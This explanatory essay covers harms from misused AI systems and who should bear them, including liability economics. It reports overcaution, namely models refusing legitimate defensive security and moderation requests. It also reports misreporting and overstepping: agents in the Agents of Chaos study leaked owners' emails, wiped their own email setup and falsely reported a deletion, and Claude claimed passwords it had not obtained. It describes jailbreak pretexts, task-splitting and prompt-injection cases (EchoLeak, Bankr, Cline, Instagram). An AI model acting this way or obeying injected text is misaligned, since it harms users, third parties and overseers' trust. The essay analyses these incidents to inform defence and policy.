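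The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security firm testing a client's defences, and by splitting the job into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its likely value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions in each intrusion. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. This was a 2025 model, and later ones may not make the same mistakes.

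A targeted organisation would have seen very little of the campaign. It might have noticed unusual traffic, or a login with a real employee's password at a strange hour, but nothing that identified the model. Anthropic, which could see the attackers' use of the model, noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. A target that learned of the attack this way depended on the monitoring of a company it might never have dealt with. The notice came after the attackers had started, and the organisation still had to find out what they had taken, change its passwords and perhaps tell its own customers.

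In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and had threatened to publish it unless they paid. Some demands exceeded $500,000. When a hospital's data is stolen, its patients lose their privacy whether or not it pays, and they are even further removed from the model than the hospital is.

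These accounts come from Claude's developer, Anthropic, which chose which cases to publish and didn't name the victims. Outsiders therefore can't compare its version with the victims' or work out how much the attacks cost. The accounts also don't show that the attacks would have failed without Claude. In the espionage campaign, the attackers relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download, so a capable state might have reached some of the same targets with more staff and time.

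### What the victims could have done beforehand

The women in the pictures and the organisations under attack had no say in the safeguards that failed. They didn't choose the model, and nobody warned them that someone was about to use it against them.

Most of these people had no contract with the developer covering the misuse, though this is less clear for people on X. Many of those targeted with Grok had X accounts and had accepted the network's terms to post their own photographs. The headline of Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* suggests that a victim who asks Grok to delete a picture may also bind herself to terms that decide where she can sue. Such a contract gave her no control over the image editor, and if it has any effect, it makes her worse off.

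The organisations had ways to protect themselves that weren't available to their patients and customers. They could fix known weaknesses in their software and require a second proof of identity at login. These measures work whether or not the attacker has an AI model.

The obvious way for a woman to keep her face out of an image editor is to post no photographs. In July 2026 the IWF and Britain's National Crime Agency warned parents that criminals could turn even everyday photos of children into abuse images. But staying offline is a disadvantage for anyone who needs to be visible for work, and it doesn't always help. Jane Doe 4 alleges that the man who misused her childhood photograph was a member of her family.

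### What incident databases can show

It would help to know how often people are harmed by systems they never used. Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that compiles entries from news coverage. Such collections can show that a kind of harm has occurred, roughly when reporters first noticed it, and whether the same product appears repeatedly.

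Incident databases are a poor measure of how often harm occurs. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is one entry covering around 3 million images, and an entry about one faked photograph at one school would also count as one. A rising number of entries might therefore mean more harm, or just more press coverage. The entry's AI-written summary also calls all 3 million images non-consensual, which the study behind the number hadn't established, and anyone who copies the summary will repeat the mistake.

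Lists of harms omit cases that nobody reports, such as a company that quietly pays a ransom or a woman who never finds the AI-generated picture of her. Even a complete list wouldn't show how often safeguards fail, because calculating that rate also requires the number of attempts. Only developers can count attempts, and even they can't do so for open-weight models.

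## Users and businesses whose own AI is turned against them

People who use an AI agent have more control over it than the women in Grok's pictures had over Grok, because they chose the product and decide which accounts to connect to it. But an agent acts with its user's permissions, so an outsider who hijacks it can do anything the user has allowed the agent to do.

The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, says that whether the agent follows this instruction or the user's request depends on how the model ranks different sources of instructions and how much authority the text seems to have. If the agent follows the attacker's instruction, it does so with its usual tools. The bank or email service then receives a request from the right account with a valid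 login, so it has little reason to refuse.

### What an outsider can take

An attacker can steal private data this way only if the system has access to that data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and has some way of sending information out. The programmer Simon Willison, who explains these conditions in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025), calls them the "lethal trifecta".

An attacker can steal money through an agent that reads his text and can make payments, even if the agent has no access to secrets. The user could also lose an account if the agent can change passwords, or have her reputation damaged if it can send email from her address.

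An attacker can also do harm without taking anything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public hacking competition with 41 scenarios, designed with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, which would have caused a real user to miss the deadline.

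The developer, the deployer and the user each control some of the conditions for such a loss.

| Condition for a loss | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the attacker's text | Little control | Chooses which sources the agent can read | Chooses which inboxes and files to connect |
| The model follows the text | Trains the model to resist | Picks the model and can add filters | Almost no control |
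| The agent can reach something valuable | Little control | Sets the permissions | Chooses which accounts to connect |
| The agent can send, spend or change things | Little control | Chooses the tools and limits them | Can switch tools off, if the product allows it |
| Nobody stops the action in time | Little control | Decides which actions need confirmation | Can say no, if the agent asks |

When the developer and deployer are separate companies, the developer mainly controls one of the five conditions, but only the developer can retrain a closed model. The deployer has some control over all five. Its most reliable option is to withhold a tool from the agent, since an attacker cannot make the agent send email if it has no way to do so.

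"No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection," Mick McNeil, the head of Deliverance AI, which sells agent software, told Constantin (2026) in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*. The view in that headline is convenient for a vendor because it leaves the responsibility with the customer, though a bank does decide what its agent may do with an account.

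### EchoLeak and the five-month fix

In January 2025 the security firm Aim warned Microsoft that outsiders could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and files. The attacker only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot would read in the background without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot would then collect sensitive information from internal files and hide where the instructions had come from (Fortune, 2025).

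Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, according to The Decoder. Aim, which named the flaw EchoLeak, kept it secret until June, when Microsoft had finished fixing it. Microsoft says no customers were affected. If so, EchoLeak was only a demonstration, but customers would have struggled to check whether they had been affected because the attack hid its source.

Many published hijackings are demonstrations like this one. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Headlines don't always make clear whether an attack was only a demonstration. The summary of OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) describes weaknesses that Capsule Security discovered in Microsoft and Salesforce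 software for building business agents, although the title sounds like a report of stolen data. An attacker could have extracted company data by filling in a public form. Both vendors released patches.

### Two attacks outside the laboratory

On 4 May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok's X account. The payment service Bankr had created the wallet automatically, as it does for every X account that interacts with it. Bankr's agent makes payments that people request in X posts. The attacker posted a disguised message that led Grok to publish a payment command, and Bankr's agent carried it out, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

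Bankr's developers had built an earlier version of the agent to ignore Grok's posts, because one model might pass hostile instructions to another, but they left that block out when they rewrote the agent. They had added a stronger block by the time CryptoSlate published its account. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients could also have stopped the transfer, whatever Grok wrote.

Bankr's developer said 80% of the money had come back. Who lost the rest is less clear. The developer said the wallet is controlled by whoever controls Grok's X account, not by Bankr or xAI's staff.

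The other attack reached people who had never dealt with the hijacked agent. In December 2025, Cline, which makes a programming assistant, set up a bot running on Anthropic's Claude to sort problem reports filed on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the bot could run commands on the machine where it worked. A stranger could therefore use an instruction in a report's title to reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.

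The researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until he went public on 9 February, then removed the bot within half an hour. But according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), its staff deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one working. On 17 February somebody used the exposed credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

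The altered program installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, without asking, but the attacker could just as easily have chosen malicious software. Cline describes the effect on users as low and found no sign that anyone had taken their data. However, an OpenClaw agent set up on a personal computer can by default use all the files and passwords on it.

### Agents of Chaos

In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested what happens when agents deal with many people over a longer period (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a group chat, and was supposed to serve the interests of its owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

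Researchers testing AI agents often obtained private information just by asking for it. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails from its owner's account, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it, along with bank and medical details. The researchers had invented these details for the test, but in a real inbox, the people who wrote the emails would have lost their privacy too.

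The agents were also bad at recognising their owners. When a researcher changed his display name to the owner's, an agent detected that the account was different. He then opened a new private chat, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt, and it accepted him as the owner. It deleted its own memory files and gave him administrative access. In a later test, a researcher impersonated the owner in the same way and told an agent that a named man was planning violence. The agent emailed the accusation to its entire contact list.

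In one case that involved no theft or impersonation, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so with her approval it wiped its whole email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. An owner who relied on such reports might not discover a loss until much later.

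The agents resisted some attacks. One rejected more than fourteen variations on a fake administrator's command, and another wouldn't alter a bank account number in stored emails. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

Shapira and colleagues looked for failures that could happen but didn't estimate how often they would. They also gave the agents far more freedom than a careful business would, with no restrictions on which tools they could use. Newer models may well resist more of these tricks, but better training alone wouldn't enable an agent to identify who is behind a display name. The deployer has to provide a reliable way to check identity.

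Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be to blame for the wiped email: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw and the company that trained the model. They don't decide which of these is responsible, but they say those who build and deploy agents should at least state what human oversight exists and what it can realistically prevent.

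### When customers talk a company's chatbot into something

Businesses also put chatbots in front of the public, and some visitors manipulate them for fun. In December 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said, then got it to accept his offer of one dollar for a new Tahoe, a large and expensive car. The dealer took the chatbot down and didn't sell him the car. A month later a customer of the delivery company DPD got the company's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was. DPD switched off the AI part of the service.

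These companies were embarrassed and lost the use of a chatbot, but they probably lost little money. In common-law countries such as the United States, a buyer who knows an offer isn't serious generally can't hold the seller to it.

An honest customer is in a much stronger position, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

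Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal disagreed and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

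Nobody had attacked the chatbot in Moffatt v. Air Canada, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning could matter after an attack. If an outsider planted false refund terms in a document that a shop's chatbot reads, a customer who believed them would be acting as reasonably as Moffatt did. Under that reasoning, the shop couldn't simply blame its chatbot and would have to show that it had taken reasonable care against tampering.

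When a chatbot makes a promise, the company at least has time to refuse to honor it, but a support bot that can change accounts may do the damage before any employee sees the conversation. This happened in spring 2026 with Instagram, whose owner, Meta, had introduced an AI assistant to help people locked out of their accounts. Attackers asked the assistant to email them password reset links for other people's accounts, and it did.

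The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. That number is an upper limit, because some of the people who used the links may have been the accounts' rightful owners. The notice dates the start of the breach to 17 April. Meta discovered it about six weeks later, on 31 May, and switched the assistant off the same day. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that the attackers could take over an account and read its private messages. Meta said it didn't know what information, if any, they had looked at.

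In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta said that the AI tool itself "worked properly" and blamed a bug in separate code that should have checked that the email address belonged to the account. If so, the attackers didn't have to defeat a safeguard, because the one that mattered wasn't working. Meta controlled both the assistant and the code around it. Meta also said users could have protected themselves by turning on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Tangermann had earlier reported in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (2026) that the attackers could get past that too.

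### Why small businesses are exposed

Meta could switch off its assistant, repair the code and check its other products for the same mistake. But a small shop that rents a model and buys its chatbot from a software company can't examine the model for weaknesses or retrain it after an attack, and it may not have the logs to work out what went wrong.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a mild case in which researchers asked a Kimi agent about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and its answer broke off with "An unknown error occurred". Shapira and colleagues traced the problem to the model's Chinese supplier, which was cutting off answers on politically sensitive subjects. A business with the same agent would have seen only the error message and could not easily have told whether the cause was the supplier's policy, a bug or an attack.

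The EchoLeak flaw put Microsoft's customers in a similar position, whatever their size. For five months only Microsoft could fix Copilot, and its customers didn't know it needed fixing. Aim had good reason to keep quiet, since publishing the flaw would also have told criminals about it. But firms that might have disconnected Copilot from their most sensitive files were never warned of the risk during that time.

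A small business can still limit what its agent can do. Cline couldn't retrain Claude, but it could have blocked the bot from running commands, and it has since said that any future bot of this kind will have read-only access. Setting such limits in advance takes someone who understands how the agent connects to the business's other systems. Cline, a software company, missed the danger when it set up the bot, then left Khan's warning unanswered for more than five weeks. A dentist's office with a booking assistant is unlikely to do better, and its contract with the supplier may leave it with much of the loss.

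## What defences cost lawful users

Restricting an agent also makes it less useful to its owner, but the owner can at least weigh the lost convenience against the risk. A developer decides how strict its filter is, while customers who have done nothing wrong bear much of the burden.

### Choosing a threshold

A filter typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful and blocks those above a chosen threshold. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. A nurse's question about the fatal dose of a drug may score higher than a criminal's well-disguised request. Lowering the threshold therefore stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests (false positives).

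Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service's filter checks 100 million harmless requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or 500,000. It also checks the 10,000 hostile attempts a day from the earlier example and blocks 99% of them, or 9,900. About 98% of the requests it blocks are then harmless, even though it classifies at least 99% of each kind correctly.

Now suppose the company lowers the threshold, which halves the missed attacks from 100 to 50 a day but doubles the false positives from 500,000 to a million. If 5% of missed attacks lead to a loss averaging $2,000, the change prevents 2.5 losses a day, totalling $5,000. That is one cent for each extra blocked request, and a user who has to rephrase a question probably loses more than a cent's worth of time.

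The result changes if the filter also guards against a disaster. Halving a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss would be worth another $50 million a year, which raises the break-even point to about 28 cents per blocked request. A very strict filter is therefore easier to justify for biological weapons than for phishing emails. In both cases, though, most of the people who lose time to the filter would not have been harmed without it.

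### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets only slightly past the filter may reach only the harmless material in the margin.

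Anthropic's cybersecurity filters are meant to stop obviously criminal work such as writing ransomware. They also stop penetration testing, in which experts break into a client's systems with permission, because Anthropic can't yet reliably tell who has permission. Anthropic considers some other tasks low-risk, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, but still blocks "a large fraction" of these requests. Even debugging, which it wants to allow, can set off the filters.

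At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's filters passed requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both justified and mistaken blocks. The rate differed widely between users because the company had blocked almost all biology questions. When a reporter asked Fable 5 how misinformation about cancer spreads online, the system switched to the weaker model, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026).

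In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter and cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. But virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits, so the model still wasn't "usable for professional biology research and drug development", as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges. The company offers less restricted versions to some vetted professionals.

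A better filter can block fewer lawful requests without letting more attacks through, which moving the threshold can't do. Fable 5.1, released in September, has a wider safety margin than Fable 5 but produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. Some of that drop may come from Anthropic's decision to let everyone use the new model to look for flaws in source code, rather than from better filtering.

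Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix the problem. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

### Thirty days of records

Anthropic also requires a 30-day record of all traffic to and from Fable 5, because filters can miss attacks spread over many requests. Customers therefore cannot have zero data retention, under which the supplier keeps nothing, even if they reach the model through another company's cloud service.

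Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Even so, a law firm that uses Fable 5 on a client's documents must accept that a copy will sit on someone else's computers for a month. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the government could also gain visibility into records kept for safety monitoring.

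Anthropic acknowledged that the retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers". The company also uses the records to find and reduce false positives, which benefits lawful users. In September it introduced an alternative for business customers that it says protects them as well as zero retention, while still letting the company police misuse.

### Whose requests models refuse

Safeguards are a particular problem for security workers, who need to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help closing off weaknesses in a system and none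 of the requests about reading activity logs.

The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, but only 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers removed that statement. Some suspicion of the claim is reasonable, because attackers make it too, as the group that used Claude Code for espionage did. Honest defenders are refused more often as a result, unless the developer can check who they are outside the conversation.

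People who build AI models face a different restriction. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed to a passage in Fable 5's safety document saying that Anthropic had limited the model's usefulness for developing advanced language models. These users apparently weren't told when the restriction applied, as someone is when their biology question goes to a weaker model, so they couldn't tell whether it had caused a bad answer.

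Refusals also vary by subject. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language, as a moderator might. Attacks on nationality were 1.63 times as common among refused posts as among all posts. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. The models also refused more often when posts were more toxic, which may explain some of the difference.

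It is less clear that speakers of less common languages get more refusals. Im and colleagues found that the models refused English posts more often than posts in most of the other languages they tested. Translating the English posts into Chinese, rewriting them in Chinese and translating them back cut refusals from 11.78% to 1.09%. *TukaBench* (2026), which tested English and six African languages, found that models often refused close to half of harmless prompts, apparently because the prompts contained alarming words. The clearer difference between languages was that the models gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in the African ones. Those answers also make the models less useful, but they may result from the models' poor command of the languages rather than from safeguards.

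A user's stated identity can also affect how often a model refuses. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 12B refused identical prompts at different rates depending on the race the user gave. The comparison covered only the 706 prompts on which the model's behaviour varied, so the gap across all prompts would be smaller. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that false refusals also varied with the user's supposed race, gender and religion, but that the choice of model had the largest effect.

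### How a jailbreak report took Fable 5 offline

The burden on lawful users was much greater in June 2026, when the US government responded to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted partners. The models' ability to break into software was the main reason for Fable 5's strict cyber filters.

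Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past those filters, and Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about all the leading models, including those from other companies.

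At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular AI model.

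Officials said Anthropic had left them little choice. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Another official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

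An official also told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because none had reached Mythos's level. This is probably the government's best argument. Only Fable 5's filters kept the public from using those abilities, so a hole in them could matter more than one in a weaker model's filters. Other evidence suggested that the filters could fail. The UK's AI Security Institute had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), and its testers had sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

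Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

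Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Administration officials, by contrast, told Fox Business that the workaround opened up the restricted model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results Amazon reported weren't dangerous, but they don't establish what a more determined attacker could have got from Fable 5 with the same technique.

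Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and government researchers tested it. The company says the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the filter interrupts programmers' work and makes them almost no safer, although it did help bring the model back.

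On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The dispute prompted Anthropic to work on the jailbreak severity scale.

### Who lost, and who got money back

Customers went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's other models still worked, so most people lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own products also had to switch models. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that might call the suspended models, disable or redirect it, and keep records. A replacement model might also need a new review to check that it met the promises these businesses had made to their own customers.

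Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 security executives and experts told the government in an open letter that it had taken the best models away from defenders. They also wrote that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. If so, the ban did little to stop attackers, but defenders also had reasonable substitutes.

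The British MP Al Carns complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost access. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few hospitals could have come to depend on it unless they had used it before release. The directive did treat foreigners worse in principle, and they went without Mythos 5 for longer because the government approved its return for US organisations first.

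Anthropic apologised to its customers but offered only limited compensation. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which cites Forbes, subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June. The offer excluded anyone who kept paying in the hope that Fable 5 would return.

Anthropic had also promised subscribers Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June. When the model came back, the company at first included it only until 7 July, and TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* noted that this fell short of the original offer. Anthropic later extended the period to 19 July, so subscribers who stayed got more days than first promised, though they could use only half of their weekly limit on Fable 5.

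Some subscribers then received $100 in credits, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) describes these as help with the move to paying separately for Fable 5 and doesn't mention the suspension. Neither the refunds nor the credits covered what businesses had spent on switching models. They would have had to rely on their contracts, but Tech Jacks Solutions warned that standard service agreements typically don't cover a suspension ordered by a government.

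## Arguments about who should bear the remaining loss

Contracts settle little between a developer and someone who never signed one, such as a woman shown in a fake picture, so a court or legislature has to decide whether she bears the loss or someone else pays. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The difference matters most for residual risk, because if every company took reasonable care, a negligence rule leaves the victim with the whole remaining loss.

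Economists judge these rules mainly by how much harm they prevent and at what cost, and many lawyers and philosophers care more about fairness.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi (1970) wrote in *The costs of accidents* that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them as far as it fairly can. It follows that some accidents aren't worth preventing. If a precaution costs $10,000 and would prevent a single loss of $100, people are better off overall without it.

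The cheapest cost avoider is, roughly, whoever can prevent a loss at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article, proposed making that party strictly liable. The court would decide only who was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. It wouldn't have to work out which precautions were worthwhile. A party that knows it will pay for the accident has a strong incentive to make the comparison properly.

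This approach is attractive for AI because a judge is badly placed to say how a model should have been trained. But the cheapest cost avoider depends on the attack. If a hidden instruction makes an email assistant forward someone's bank statements, the cheapest cost avoider is probably the deployer, which could have made the assistant ask first. If a jailbreak works on a closed model in many products, it is more likely the developer, which can retrain the model once for everybody. Once someone has downloaded and retrained an open-weight model, the attacker may be the only candidate.

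Calabresi and Hirschoff acknowledge that the party best able to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them isn't always the one best able to act on that comparison, and that a court then has to weigh the parties' advantages. This is common with AI agents, since the developer knows more about the model's weaknesses but the deployer controls the tools.

### The Hand formula

Under negligence, the court makes the comparison itself. The best-known formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court. In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the lines holding a row of barges in New York harbour, and the barges broke loose. One barge, the Anna C, hit a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had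 been away since the previous evening and nobody noticed the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty to guard against such accidents depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P × L should be the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. The precaution's cost should also be spread over everything it prevents. Calabresi and Hirschoff give the example of a $100 safety device that prevents ten equal accidents, at a cost of $10 per accident. Likewise, the cost of a filter that stops phishing, malware and fake pictures should be spread over all the harms it prevents.

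The Anna C's owner was itself a victim of the accident, but Hand's court held that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Similar reasoning could reduce what a business recovers if it ignored a warning about its own AI agent.

### Three parties and $10 million

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agent causes third parties an expected loss of $10 million a year. The developer could cut the loss to $4 million by spending $2 million on training and filters. The deployer could halve whatever loss remained by spending $1 million on a step where users confirm risky actions.

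| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Developer only | $2m | $4m | $6m |
| Deployer only | $1m | $5m | $6m |
| Both | $3m | $2m | $5m |

Both precautions pass the Hand formula because each saves more than it costs, even when the other company has already acted. With the deployer's confirmation step in place, the developer's spending of $2 million cuts the loss from $5 million to $2 million, saving $3 million. With the developer's care in place, the deployer's spending of $1 million saves $2 million.

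Looking for a single cheapest cost avoider works less well. Either company alone can bring the total down to $6 million, but making only one of them liable would give the other no legal reason to act. They could still bargain, since a strictly liable developer that had already taken care would gain by paying the deployer up to $2 million to add its $1 million step. That is feasible with one deployer, but a developer with thousands would struggle to negotiate with each one and check that it had taken the step.

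Applying a negligence rule to both companies solves this problem. If only the developer is careful, the deployer saves $1 million but faces $4 million in expected liability. If only the deployer is careful, the developer saves $2 million but faces $5 million in expected liability. So both take care, neither is liable, and the victims bear the remaining $2 million loss.

Now suppose the developer is strictly liable, but a careless deployer has to pay in its place. The deployer adds its step for the same reason as before. The developer can then expect to pay $5 million in compensation if it does nothing, or $4 million in total if it takes care ($2 million for the care and $2 million in compensation). It therefore takes care and compensates the victims for their $2 million loss.

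| Rule | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Victims bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Strict liability for the developer only | $6m | $0 | $0 | $6m |
| Negligence for both | $2m | $1m | $2m | $5m |
| Strict liability for the developer, negligence for the deployer | $4m | $1m | $0 | $5m |

The last two rules produce the same care at the same total cost, so the choice between them must depend on something other than encouraging care. That choice decides whether the victims or the developer bears the $2 million.

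### How much people use it

One such consideration is how widely the companies offer the agent. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how carefully someone does something from how much of it he does, which economists call his activity level. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, and they hit more of them the more they drive. Under negligence, a careful driver doesn't pay for these accidents, so he may take trips that are worth less to him than the harm they can be expected to cause. Under strict liability, he pays for that harm, so he skips those trips.

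For businesses, the effect works through prices. Shavell imagines careful taxi drivers who aren't liable for the pedestrians they hit. Their fares leave out the cost of those accidents, so people take too many taxis. The price of an AI agent could similarly leave out strangers' losses. If use of the agent in the example doubled, the remaining loss would rise from $2 million to $4 million even if both companies were careful. Under negligence, the victims would bear the whole increase, whereas a strictly liable developer would have to count it when deciding how many people should get the agent and on what terms.

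This is a good argument for strict liability when the victims are strangers, but it is weaker when they are customers. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning take it into account, and eat out less if it is high. But if they know only the average risk across restaurants, a restaurant that isn't liable gains nothing from being cleaner than its competitors. Shavell concludes that in this situation courts shouldn't let a seller argue that its customers accepted the risk. Similarly, many buyers of AI agents may have read that prompt injection is a danger, but they can't easily tell which product resists it best.

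Victims can also change how much they engage in a risky activity. If drivers always pay, careful pedestrians have no financial reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no rule based on the harm and on how careful each side was can give both sides the right activity level, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. This matters little for fake pictures of women, since nobody should want women to appear in public less often, but it matters more for a business deciding how many accounts to connect to its AI agent.

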